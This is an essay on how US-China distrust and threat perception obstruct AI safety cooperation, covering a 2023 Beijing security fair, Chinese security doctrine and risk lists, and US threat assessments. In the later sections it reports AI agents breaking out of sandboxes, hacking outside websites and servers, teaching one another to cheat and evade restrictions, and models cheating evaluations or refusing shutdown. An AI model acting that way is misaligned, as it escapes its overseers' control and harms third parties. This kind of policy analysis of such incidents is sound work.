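# How US-China distrust and threat perception obstruct cooperation on AI safety

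## The 2023 report from a Beijing security fair and the question it raised

On 21 June 2023 the Associated Press (AP) published *Cooperation or competition?*, Dake Kang's report from a trade fair for security equipment in Beijing. Kang described police and surveillance suppliers who were busy protecting their weak points against the United States and other outside actors. He took this as a sign of how difficult it would be to get the US and Chinese governments to cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). According to the headline, China's security industry saw the United States as a bigger threat than AI.

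The report bears on a wider problem in US-China relations. The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and researchers in both have warned of dangers that would cross borders. One remedy is AI safety cooperation, meaning joint or coordinated work to prevent accidents, loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI. It can range from exchanging information to agreeing on binding limits. Such cooperation is unlikely to get far if it is opposed by either country's security establishment, meaning the military, intelligence, police and policy bodies that decide what threatens a state and respond to it. Those bodies act on threat perception, a judgement of how able and willing another actor, or a technology, is to do harm. If they judge the rival to be far more dangerous than the technology, a proposal for joint safety work starts at a disadvantage.

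### The fair and the people who spoke there

Security China 2023 was the sixteenth in a series of public-safety technology exhibitions. According to one exhibitor, the security equipment company ZKTeco (2023), it covered nearly 70,000 square metres, had more than 500 exhibitors and ran from 7 to 9 June, though Associated Press' *Cooperation or competition?* (2023) gives its length as four days. China's commerce ministry and law enforcement bodies backed the event, according to AFP's *AI, facial recognition tech front and centre at China security expo* (2023). SenseTime, an AI software company, showed cameras that detect fights, smoking and missing face masks. Zohetec advertised face recognition at 150 metres. The US government had blacklisted many of the companies present, including SenseTime and the camera-maker Hikvision, over their alleged part in repression. Sales staff told AFP that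 the few foreign customers came mostly from Russia and the Middle East. A photograph with the AP report shows the booth of the police department that sets standards for security technology.

SecurityWeek's *Cooperation or Competition?* contains the full AP report, which includes remarks from five named people at the fair. Fan Weicheng, who directed the Center for Public Safety Research at Tsinghua University, showed the audience an AI-generated figure of Barack Obama speaking to illustrate the deceptive video that anyone could now make. He said the technology "contains a great potential danger". Chinese academics were working on an "early warning system" for disruptive technology, with indexes and formulas to measure how a new technology could affect China's national security. Fan mentioned the United States once, when he listed it with Russia, Germany and Japan as countries that already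 had a national security strategy.

Liu Caixia, a director at a Chinese policing research institute, spoke of fear among academics and recalled science-fiction films in which intelligent machines keep humans as pets. Liu's answer was to push forward and deploy AI in new fields. Li Congting, chief AI scientist at the video surveillance manufacturer Uniview, warned that chatbots had become so good at conversation that people felt a real person was behind them, which made the potential for fraud "very high".

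Gao Lei, a top official at a state-run enterprise under the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, criticized the United States most sharply. Gao said that innovation had become "the main battlefield of international geopolitics", that the United States had "escalated its suppression" of China's technology industry, and that it was "imperative" to replace American technology with local chips. (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin and Triolo, 2026), on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference three years later, found Chinese companies adapting to their shortage of computing power.) The fifth speaker, Su Yu of the telecoms operator China Mobile, discussed drones that the company was supplying to the Hong Kong police. Officers could now fly them from their desks, which Su presented as a gain in efficiency.

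The report appeared in a tense week, just after Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, had visited Beijing. He assured his hosts that Washington wanted to "de-risk and diversify" and had no plan to decouple the two economies. Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official, demanded that the United States "abandon suppression of China's technological development". Gao and Wang both used the word "suppression".

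### The Party's security meeting of 30 May 2023

Eight days before the fair opened, China's National Security Commission had discussed AI. The Commission is the Communist Party body that coordinates security work, and Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, chaired the meeting. It was the Commission's first announced meeting since the Party congress of October 2022. The official summary, which China's State Council published in English, mentions AI in part of one sentence. Officials were to maintain political security, "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" and speed up work on a system to monitor national security risks and give early warning of them.

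The order of that list matters because political security comes before AI, which is paired with network data. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, explains that political security is essentially the security of the regime: the socialist system, the Party's leadership, and the authority of its Central Committee with Xi at the core. Bloomberg, drawing on state television's account, described the meeting as the latest call to tighten Beijing's control over the country's information networks. On this reading, the Commission cared about AI largely because of what it might do to information and public order. An official newspaper, the *Beijing Youth Daily*, also wrote of ensuring "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI", so the idea of keeping the technology under control was present from the start, though the phrase doesn't specify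 what sort of control the Party had in mind.

By coincidence, hundreds of scientists and executives, including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement published that same Tuesday on the website of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported the two events together, but their concerns were not quite the same. The signatories were worried about human survival, while the Commission was concerned with the security of the Chinese state and the Party that runs it.

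The summary does not mention the United States. Xi's commission wrote of worst-case scenarios, "dangerous storms" and the need for a favourable external environment, and Chinese readers in May 2023 would easily have guessed which country it meant. But the commission, China's highest security body, did not publicly say whether it considered the United States or AI the greater threat.

The meeting gives some context for Fan's remarks at the fair. The Commission adopted guidelines on building the early-warning system, and within ten days Fan was telling visitors about academic work on early warning for disruptive technology. He may have been describing a contribution to the state's programme or just borrowing its language. Greitens notes that early warning had already appeared in the Party's work report of October 2022, and she regards Xi's statements on such themes as a roadmap for policy,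 not just rhetoric. Such a system would measure harm to China's national security, which could come from a faulty or uncontrollable model or equally from a good model in American hands.

### How much the report can prove

None of the five people compared the two dangers. Three of them, Fan, Liu and Li, voiced concern about AI, each for a different reason. Gao complained about the United States and, in the published remarks, did not discuss the dangers of AI. Su discussed neither. The report's opening sentence lists hackers, advances in AI and pressure from rival governments as the industry's worries, without ranking them. The ranking comes from the headline, which at least one newspaper changed. Macau Daily Times' *Cooperation or competition?* called the United States the bigger "competitor", and its shortened text omits Gao.

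Kang heard little talk at the fair of cooperation with the United States, and visitors told him that China had to make its own products. The organisers had chosen an official theme that began with "Independent Innovation". This is still decent evidence of where the industry was putting its effort, but it is weaker evidence of what people in the industry feared most. A company that loses its supply of American chips has a problem this year, at a cost it can calculate, whereas the danger Liu described has no date and would affect everybody. A manager could therefore spend all their time on the chip problem and still think the other danger was worse.

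Commercial interests also mattered. The exhibitors had come to sell AI, and Chinese chipmakers gain when the police replace American parts, so there was unlikely to be much talk on the exhibition floor of AI as the main threat to the country. Companies have continued to market AI to the police since then. Vivian Wang, in *China's security state sells an AI dream*, described officers walking past robot dogs into a Beijing hotel ballroom, where companies promoted AI to them.

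Meiya Pico, a surveillance company under American sanctions, declined an interview and cited a blanket ban on speaking with foreign media, according to the text in SecurityWeek. People who do talk to an American news agency in such conditions may keep to the official line, and Gao's vocabulary fits it. Gao's private views on chips and AI are unknown.

The most serious limit of the AP report's evidence is the rank of the speakers, who were suppliers, a police researcher and an academic. None of them commanded troops, ran an intelligence service or sat on Xi's commission, and Gao, the closest to the state, managed an enterprise. Their employers are firms that supply the security establishment or research bodies around it. A seminar at Tsinghua University on 31 May, the day after the Commission met, brought together people somewhat closer to the leadership, though they too were scholars and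 company experts. According to CISS's *The 66th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023), scholars from two military universities and from a think tank with ties to the intelligence service joined experts from the technology companies Baidu and iFLYTEK to discuss the security challenges of generative AI, which produces text and images. The AP report is best read as raising a good question about China's security establishment, with some suggestive evidence from its suppliers.

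### Who makes up the two security establishments

In China, authority over security is concentrated in Xi. He chairs the National Security Commission, which he set up in 2013. In 2023 his three deputies on the commission were all members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, and there are now lower commissions down to the county level. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, and its affiliated think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), publishes on Xi's security doctrine. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and, through enterprises such as Gao's, part of the security industry.

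Greitens notes that the Commission dealt mainly with domestic security in its first years. Chen Xiangyang, who directs a centre at CICIR for the study of Xi's doctrine, sums up the Chinese approach as "internal as main and external as auxiliary". China also spends more on police and domestic security than on its military, according to the Associated Press report on the May meeting. So a third danger, disorder at home and the loss of Party rule, probably ranks above the two in the headline. If so, the United States and AI count as threats largely because either might bring that about. On this view, a chatbot that discusses forbidden political subjects is a security problem even if it works exactly as its American makers intended.

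The American establishment has no single head below the president, and its members quarrel in public. The National Security Council, in the White House, coordinates the Pentagon, the State Department and intelligence agencies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The Federal Bureau of Investigation looks for foreign spies inside the United States. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a licence to sell or give access to listed technology, here mainly advanced AI chips. Congress controls funding and passes its own laws on China. The Treasury has recently joined the group because its secretary, Scott Bessent, has become a leading public voice on the AI talks with Beijing.

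Civil society and the courts limit how American police use surveillance technology more than anyone limits the Chinese police. American police have still deployed facial recognition and predictive policing, and the AP noted in its report that this adds to suspicion in China that the sanctions on Chinese surveillance companies are political.

American fears about China and about AI are also hard to separate. In the week of Xi's meeting, the national security scholars Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's careless attitude to technological risk made the growing dangers of AI worse. The two fears were still linked three years later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) listed China's progress toward frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, among the biggest unknowns in AI security. The day before it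 was published, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

### Kinds of risk, and where the rival comes in

"AI risk" covers several kinds of risk, and the other government plays a different part in each. An accident is unintended harm, as when a system that helps run a power grid, hospital or transport network fails. Loss of control means that an AI system does something its operators did not want and cannot easily stop. Liu's human pets, an idea from the cinema, are an extreme case. A milder one has since occurred. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Misuse by third parties means that criminals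 or terrorists use a working system to do harm. Li's fraudsters are an example, as is someone who uses a model to help build a biological weapon.

Military use differs from all of these because a state does it on purpose and the rival is the likely target. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also lists mass surveillance as a potential flashpoint. The two governments disagree about whether mass surveillance is a danger at all, as the Beijing fair showed.

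It is hard for the two countries to leave military matters aside and work together only on accidents, runaway systems and criminals, because they can't reliably tell these categories apart until they know what has happened. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, imagined AI agents like OpenAI's getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Officials in the affected country would have to judge quickly whether they were seeing a loss of control or a hostile act, and their judgment would depend heavily on what they already thought of the other country. Distrust can thus turn a shared technical problem into a crisis between states.

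### From exchanging notes to binding limits

Cooperation can be as simple as governments or laboratories exchanging information, for instance on how they test models. An incident channel, a standing line for one government to warn or question the other about a serious AI event, is somewhat more demanding because somebody has to answer and the caller needs a reason to believe the answer. Common standards require each government to change what its own companies do. Binding limits on building or using AI would be the most demanding form, and they would need verification, which means ways of checking that another party keeps a promise without relying on its word.

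Diplomats distinguish Track 1, official talks between governments, from Track 2, unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and companies. Blinken's visit to Beijing in June 2023 was Track 1. That same month Altman spoke by video link to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and urged Chinese and American researchers to work together on the risks of AI. His appearance was also unofficial, though looser than a regular Track 2 dialogue. People in Track 2 can try out ideas without committing their governments, but some are closer to government than the word "unofficial" suggests. A scholar from CICIR, for example, works for an institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security.

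In 2023 all this was mostly hypothetical. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His formula for trade, to "de-risk, not to decouple", was close to the one Blinken had brought to Beijing three years before. Nine days later Xi told President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026),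 from a Chinese state newspaper, reports both that appeal and China's objections to new American limits on remote access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department had issued three days before the meeting.

Both leaders have thus accepted that there is something to talk about, though it is harder to tell how much they have accepted. Nobody at the fair was heard to propose even talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In comments carried by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked what the new channel would count as an "incident" (a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion, a market crash?) and who would sit at each end. Those people may well come from the security establishments, whose job is to suspect the other side. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*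 (2026) described an interest on both sides in keeping rogue systems from getting loose, but questioned whether either would trust the other to abide by common norms. It is unclear what a joint forum can do if officials in each capital do fear the other government more than the technology.

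## How China's security establishment weighs the United States against AI

Chinese officials seldom compare the danger from the United States with the danger from AI. Instead, they publish lists of risks, often with instructions, and these lists have become much more detailed since the 2023 security fair. Understanding them requires knowing that Beijing's definition of national security covers much more than defence.

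### A doctrine that puts the Party first

Xi Jinping introduced what he calls a holistic approach to national security in April 2014, at the first full meeting of the National Security Commission. A 2025 government white paper, *China’s National Security in the New Era*, explains it at length. The approach covers 20 fields, including the armed forces, territory, food, the deep sea and the polar regions. AI is listed nineteenth and data twentieth, though the government doesn't present the order as a ranking. It puts political security, in essence the Party's hold on power, above everything else, as the "lifeline" of national security. Officials must approach every other field from that standpoint and "prevent nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats".

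A flood of faked videos, a shortage of chips and a program that ignores its operators are separate worries about AI with little in common technically. Under this doctrine, each could end up damaging the Party.

The worry about Party control is the oldest. Creemers notes in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that influence over public opinion has worried the leadership since at least 1989. In the white paper, the government promises to defend its position in ideology and public opinion, and warns of hostile forces that try to incite "color revolutions". AI that writes persuasive text for almost nothing would be useful to such forces.

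Dependence on American technology is a more sensitive subject, and the white paper treats it more frankly in Chinese than in English. In the Chinese text, the government admits that others still control some of China's key core technologies. The English text omits this admission, along with a remark that the economic recovery is not yet on firm ground. Later, the Chinese text uses a common expression for technologies that foreigners can use to hold China by the throat, while the English text has only "critical technologies". Foreign readers therefore get a weaker impression of how exposed the government believes China to be. In passages on outside pressure, the government refers to "a certain major power" and to anti-China forces in the West.

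The white paper covers the risk of AI systems escaping human control least. The government groups AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as sources of "unpredictable risks and challenges" and reports that it has built a system to regulate and assess AI. The English heading for this work is "AI safety and security", but the Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official who advocates AI *anquan* may mean protection from accidents, foreign attack, or both.

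*Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025) describes white papers as public communication tools for signalling policy priorities, and finds that this one is specific about external threats and vaguer about domestic ones. The white paper is good evidence of the doctrine and of what Beijing wants outsiders to hear, but weaker evidence of what worries the leadership most.

### Two kinds of control

In April 2025, less than three weeks before the white paper came out, the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. The official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about getting ahead. Xi said China had to "win superiority in the field of AI", which required mastering high-end chips and basic software. One of the six paragraphs of his remarks covers risk. In it, he said AI brought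 "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and an emergency response system.

Xi used the same Chinese word for "controllable" in two senses. He said that China's hardware and software should be "autonomously controllable", meaning that no foreign supplier can cut them off, and that AI itself should be safe, reliable and controllable. Replacing an American chip with a Chinese one serves the first goal but does not make the model running on it easier to control.

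The account doesn't mention the United States, explain how an AI system might get out of control, or suggest that development should ever be delayed for safety. The specialist newsletter AI Safety in China said the main themes were familiar but described the session as a strong signal that the top leadership was paying more attention to AI development and safety. It suggested that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek may have been one reason.

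### American export controls as an AI risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most technical statement of Chinese thinking. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025, and presented the third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and leads on AI rules, guided the work. The Framework's recommendations feed into national standards, which shape the rules for each industry and then companies' procedures, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews.

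According to OhmyNews, the third version includes all the catastrophic dangers that American lawmakers discuss. It also includes many risks that they don't, such as illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", loss of cultural diversity and strain on carbon targets. One clause classifies the loss of supplies because of some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that Americans use "AI risk" to mean technology that escapes human control, while the Chinese use it to mean technology that escapes the order of state and society, a risk caused partly by American technology controls.

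The same document also takes the first danger seriously, so that contrast is too simple. OhmyNews cites Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, on how the document has changed. He says the first version concentrated on flaws in the technology and its use, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third turned to robots and autonomous agents. The drafters discuss real cases in which a model cheated in an evaluation or refused a command to shut down. They want each agent to have its own identity and as few permissions as possible. They also want a human to approve its high-risk operations and its owner to withdraw its credentials when it is retired. An American safety engineer would recognise these as ordinary control measures.

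The supply-chain clause predates the disputes of 2026. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary of the first version, already lists supply chains and the "cognitive" domain among the areas of risk, so the committee has classed dependence on foreign technology as a safety matter from the beginning. If an American negotiator proposes to discuss "AI safety risks", the Chinese list may include US export policy.

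### Two lists from September 2026

Two officials ranked AI risks in September 2026. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five at a press conference on 1 September, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who heads China's main intelligence service, listed six in an article of 13 September. His list appears in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ.

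| Place | Wang Lihong, internet regulator | Chen Yixin, intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built-in technical flaws | Threats to political security |
| 2 | A leap in model abilities, with "extreme" loss of control | More powerful cyberattacks |
| 3 | Agents with far-reaching permissions | Espionage and leaks |
| 4 | Misuse, and effects on society and ethics | Foreign monopoly and technology controls |
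| 5 | "Technology hegemony" | Strain on social governance |
| 6 | | A change in the nature of war |

Wang started with the technology, saying that models are hard to interpret and that a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer. Under her second heading, she cited recent incidents at several large technology companies in which agents being tested had broken out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) and attacked real systems. She said extreme loss of control therefore called for a high degree of vigilance. She turned to the foreign rival only at the end, saying that certain countries use export controls to build barriers in the supply chain, spread their values through their advantage in training data, and publish untrue test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology.

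The complaint about test reports could be awkward in talks. Exchanges on how to test models are a popular proposal for cooperation, but a Chinese regulator has classed some foreign testing as hegemony.

Chen first warned that hostile forces were using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to fabricate political rumours in bulk and wage "cognitive warfare" on China, which he wrote had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026. On cyberattacks, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as landmarks in a new phase of automated hacking that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anybody had used either model against China. He also counted careless Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign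 AI products among the espionage risks. On monopoly, he accused "relevant countries" of restricting technology in the name of national security.

Four of Chen's six dangers come from a foreign or hostile actor, and his example of a fifth, war, is a conflict involving the United States. Only the strain on social governance comes mainly from the technology itself, through opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. None of the six involves an AI system escaping human control. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* reports that Chen mentioned neither existential risk nor slowing progress. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) carried Bloomberg's interpretation that he saw AI mainly in terms of political control, technological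 sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

The two lists most likely differ because the officials do different work. The Cyberspace Administration licenses and supervises products, so it encounters their faults. The Ministry of State Security looks for spies and subversives, and it describes AI as a tool they use. Each list also gives the institution behind it a case for more authority. Chen's list carries more political weight because he is a minister and Wang is a bureau official, but his rank doesn't make it the settled view of the state.

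Four days later, on 17 September, Chen's ministry published a notice about OpenAI agents that had reportedly taken over a German programmers' website between May and June while carrying out test tasks. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that the agents posted more than 10,000 messages and taught one another to cheat on tasks and evade restrictions. In the ministry's view, a single agent that crosses a line may still be controllable, but many agents sharing such methods means that AI's safety boundaries have already been breached. The ministry treated the agents as a security problem even though no enemy was directing them.

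The ministry's affiliated think tank, CICIR, had gone further in May. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes an essay in which CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards workable governance. CICIR cited Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, and four months later the minister cited it as an American danger to Chinese infrastructure. Both descriptions are reasonable, and a Chinese official could use Mythos to argue for talks with Washington or for greater distance from it.

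### War and escalation

Chen put war last on his list. He wrote that AI was moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and pointed to its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran to combine intelligence, identify targets and assist decisions. He argued that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. In this passage he warned of the danger of falling behind, but did not mention that such systems may pick the wrong target, or that two of them may escalate a crisis faster than commanders can follow.

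Civilian scholars in Beijing do write about those possibilities. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which organised the May 2023 seminar on generative AI. She warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that confusing a malfunction with an attack, a problem LaRoche later described, could lead to retaliation and a wider crisis. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes to build on the 2024 US-China understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons by adding detailed risk assessment methods and bringing in other nuclear powers. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

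Chen runs an intelligence service, and Xiao and Sun work at a university. None of them commands troops, so their views are a poor guide to how the People's Liberation Army weighs the risk of unreliable weapons against the risk of an American advantage. But Chen's reasoning shows the argument an officer would face if they asked for slower deployment.

### The debate among Chinese scholars

*A Reshaped World?*, published after the launch of ChatGPT, argued early on that American leadership in AI is itself the danger. Huang Rihan, a professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, then a master's student, wrote it for a Chinese journal of international security. According to Arcesati, they argued that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony, that generative AI will divide the world into haves and have-nots, and that China will find it hard to overtake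 the United States, despite Xi's hopes. They also expected Western countries to manipulate Chinese public opinion. They recommended that China counter an American-led technology alliance by creating regional organisations and sharing models, data and infrastructure with partner countries.

Huang and Yao were not senior figures, and their article alone is limited evidence of official thinking. But Arcesati observes that such pessimism became more common in China after Washington began restricting AI chip sales. Beijing's later diplomacy also resembles what Huang and Yao recommended. In July 2026 Xi celebrated the founding of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026).

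Other scholars and former officials want to work with Washington on the worst dangers. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called at Davos for official talks to resume. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a CISS report that grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution and a mediation organisation, focuses on misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. This topic suits cooperation because neither government is the threat, and one chapter is about whether China and the United States can curb such misuse together.

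Xiao (2026) made the case most fully in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published as Trump arrived in Beijing in May. She argued that neither country would benefit if small groups gained the means to attack networks or misuse biology, and that talk of "winning the AI race" made it politically hard to say so. She reported from her own experience of Track 2 meetings that many experts on both sides share similar fears. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap.

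She criticizes Washington more than Beijing. In May she asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and made no comparable demand of Beijing. By September she was describing contradictions in both governments' policies, and her examples of mutual suspicion included a case of Chinese suspicion of the United States. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned the model internally.

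Cai Cuihong of Fudan University falls somewhere between the two camps. She argues that when each country seeks safety through technological advantage, both become less secure, and so she favours exchanges on incidents, testing and fraud. But in her view China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also opposes using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Chinese advocates and critics of cooperation largely agree that American controls do harm, but they disagree about whether China should talk to Washington about other dangers while the controls remain.

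Scholars like these don't set policy, as the newsletter that collected many of their views also cautions. But their freedom to publish indicates that Beijing regards cooperation with the United States on AI as a legitimate subject. Just before the May summit, the *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, described AI safety as a shared challenge for the two countries.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

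On 12 September 2026, the day before Chen's article came out, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China and supported restrictions on chip exports.

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, and the Global Times objected to Amodei's plan to contain China, though Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* presented the Chinese reaction as a dismissal of American warnings. Mint quotes Guo as saying that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation on regulation harder, and the Global Times as calling the plan an "unrealistic delusion". The newspaper also attributed commercial motives to Amodei and warned that he could turn AI safety into a zero-sum contest, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”.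 Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting. Guo himself spoke of the need to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The Party's domestic writing is more useful for understanding its view of slowing AI development itself. In July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published Zhong's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, about a test in which two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong accepts that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, but concludes that the answer must never be to refuse to develop and use AI. Zhong argues that governments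 should build up regulation as they go.

The white paper states the general principle in its Chinese text: a failure to develop is the greatest insecurity of all. The English version softens this to "stagnation leads to insecurity". A country that sees itself as behind in chips has another reason to believe this, since a pause would preserve the American lead. In his article, Chen did not ask Chinese companies to slow down. He opened it with Xi's instructions on AI, which made innovation the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig 2026).

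Zhong also blames the risk of losing control of AI on the US approach to it. Zhong argues that the European Union regulates too strictly for innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and cites the Hugging Face incident as proof. Drexel and Kelley made the same charge against China in 2023. Some commentators in each country now agree that AI could escape control, but blame the other country for that risk.

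### Whether the ranking of 2023 still holds

The 2023 headline that ranked the United States above AI as a concern still roughly describes the Ministry of State Security's view, provided that the security of Party rule ranks above both. AI matters to Chen mostly because of what a hostile power could do with it. Wang's list, by contrast, puts failures of the technology first and foreign hegemony last.

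Loss of control is the concern that has risen most clearly since 2023. In May of that year, the National Security Commission mentioned AI only in passing. By September 2026, the regulator had ranked extreme loss of control second, and the intelligence ministry was publishing case studies of rogue agents. AFP reported in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that the hacking abilities of the best models had changed how Beijing saw the dangers, and that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among its concerns.

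The threats from the United States and from AI have also become harder to separate. In 2023 the United States threatened Chinese AI mainly by withholding chips. By 2026 American companies had built models that could find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and some of those companies' AI agents had attacked outside systems without being instructed to. A Chinese official who fears a model such as Mythos fears both the United States and AI, and would have trouble ranking the two.

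Chinese officials' statements to foreigners overlap with their orders at home, but the emphasis differs. Xi told an international audience in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. As part of the same point, he demanded that countries stop stretching the concept of national security in AI, which is Beijing's usual objection to American controls. He repeated the line about human control to Trump in November. Guo offered to work with all countries and wanted the United Nations to play the main role. In less public conversations with American officials and companies, Chinese officials raised AI safety and warned Washington against banning Chinese open-source models, according to the diplomats and academics in the Financial Times report.

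Chen's domestic instructions are mostly about capacity and supervision. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, lists what he asked for: Party leadership over the whole effort, a platform to supervise AI security, regular guidance for companies and agencies, and more research on chips, development software and applications. International cooperation comes last. Xi's line on human control is more than a slogan for foreign audiences, because the Framework requires a person to approve an agent's high-risk actions. These documents contain less domestic policy to support the offer of cooperation.

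Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, takes a harder view. He told the New York Times, in comments relayed by World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, that Chen had drawn a red line before the September talks and that Beijing would not compromise on data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. That is plausible, since the doctrine puts political security first. Such a red line would rule out any inspection that exposed Chinese data or censorship rules, but not an exchange about runaway agents, which the ministry has warned about. Xiao noted in early September that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, so many of the proposed items were coming from the United States.

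## How the American security establishment weighs China against AI

Every spring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, gives Congress a public assessment of threats to the country. China publishes nothing quite like it. The 2023 to 2026 editions span two presidencies, and all four cover both China and AI, so they allow a fair comparison over time. They are unclassified, and the secret versions may weigh threats differently. ODNI also cautioned in 2023 that the order of topics "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance", as quoted in *ODNI's “Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community”* (Erickson, 2023), a compilation of the passages on China.

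### Four annual assessments

| Edition | China | AI | Loss of control, in the passages on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Broadest and most active cyber espionage threat | One of several technologies spreading faster than governments can manage | Not named, though "dangerous outcomes" could include it |
| 2024 | Most active cyber threat, able to compete directly with the United States | A source of wealth and of "unintended consequences" | Not named |
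| 2025 | The actor most capable of threatening US interests worldwide | A Chinese ambition and a tool of the Chinese military | Not named |
| 2026 | Most active cyber threat and "most capable competitor" in AI | A "defining technology" with a section of its own | A sentence on human control and another on the risks of autonomy |

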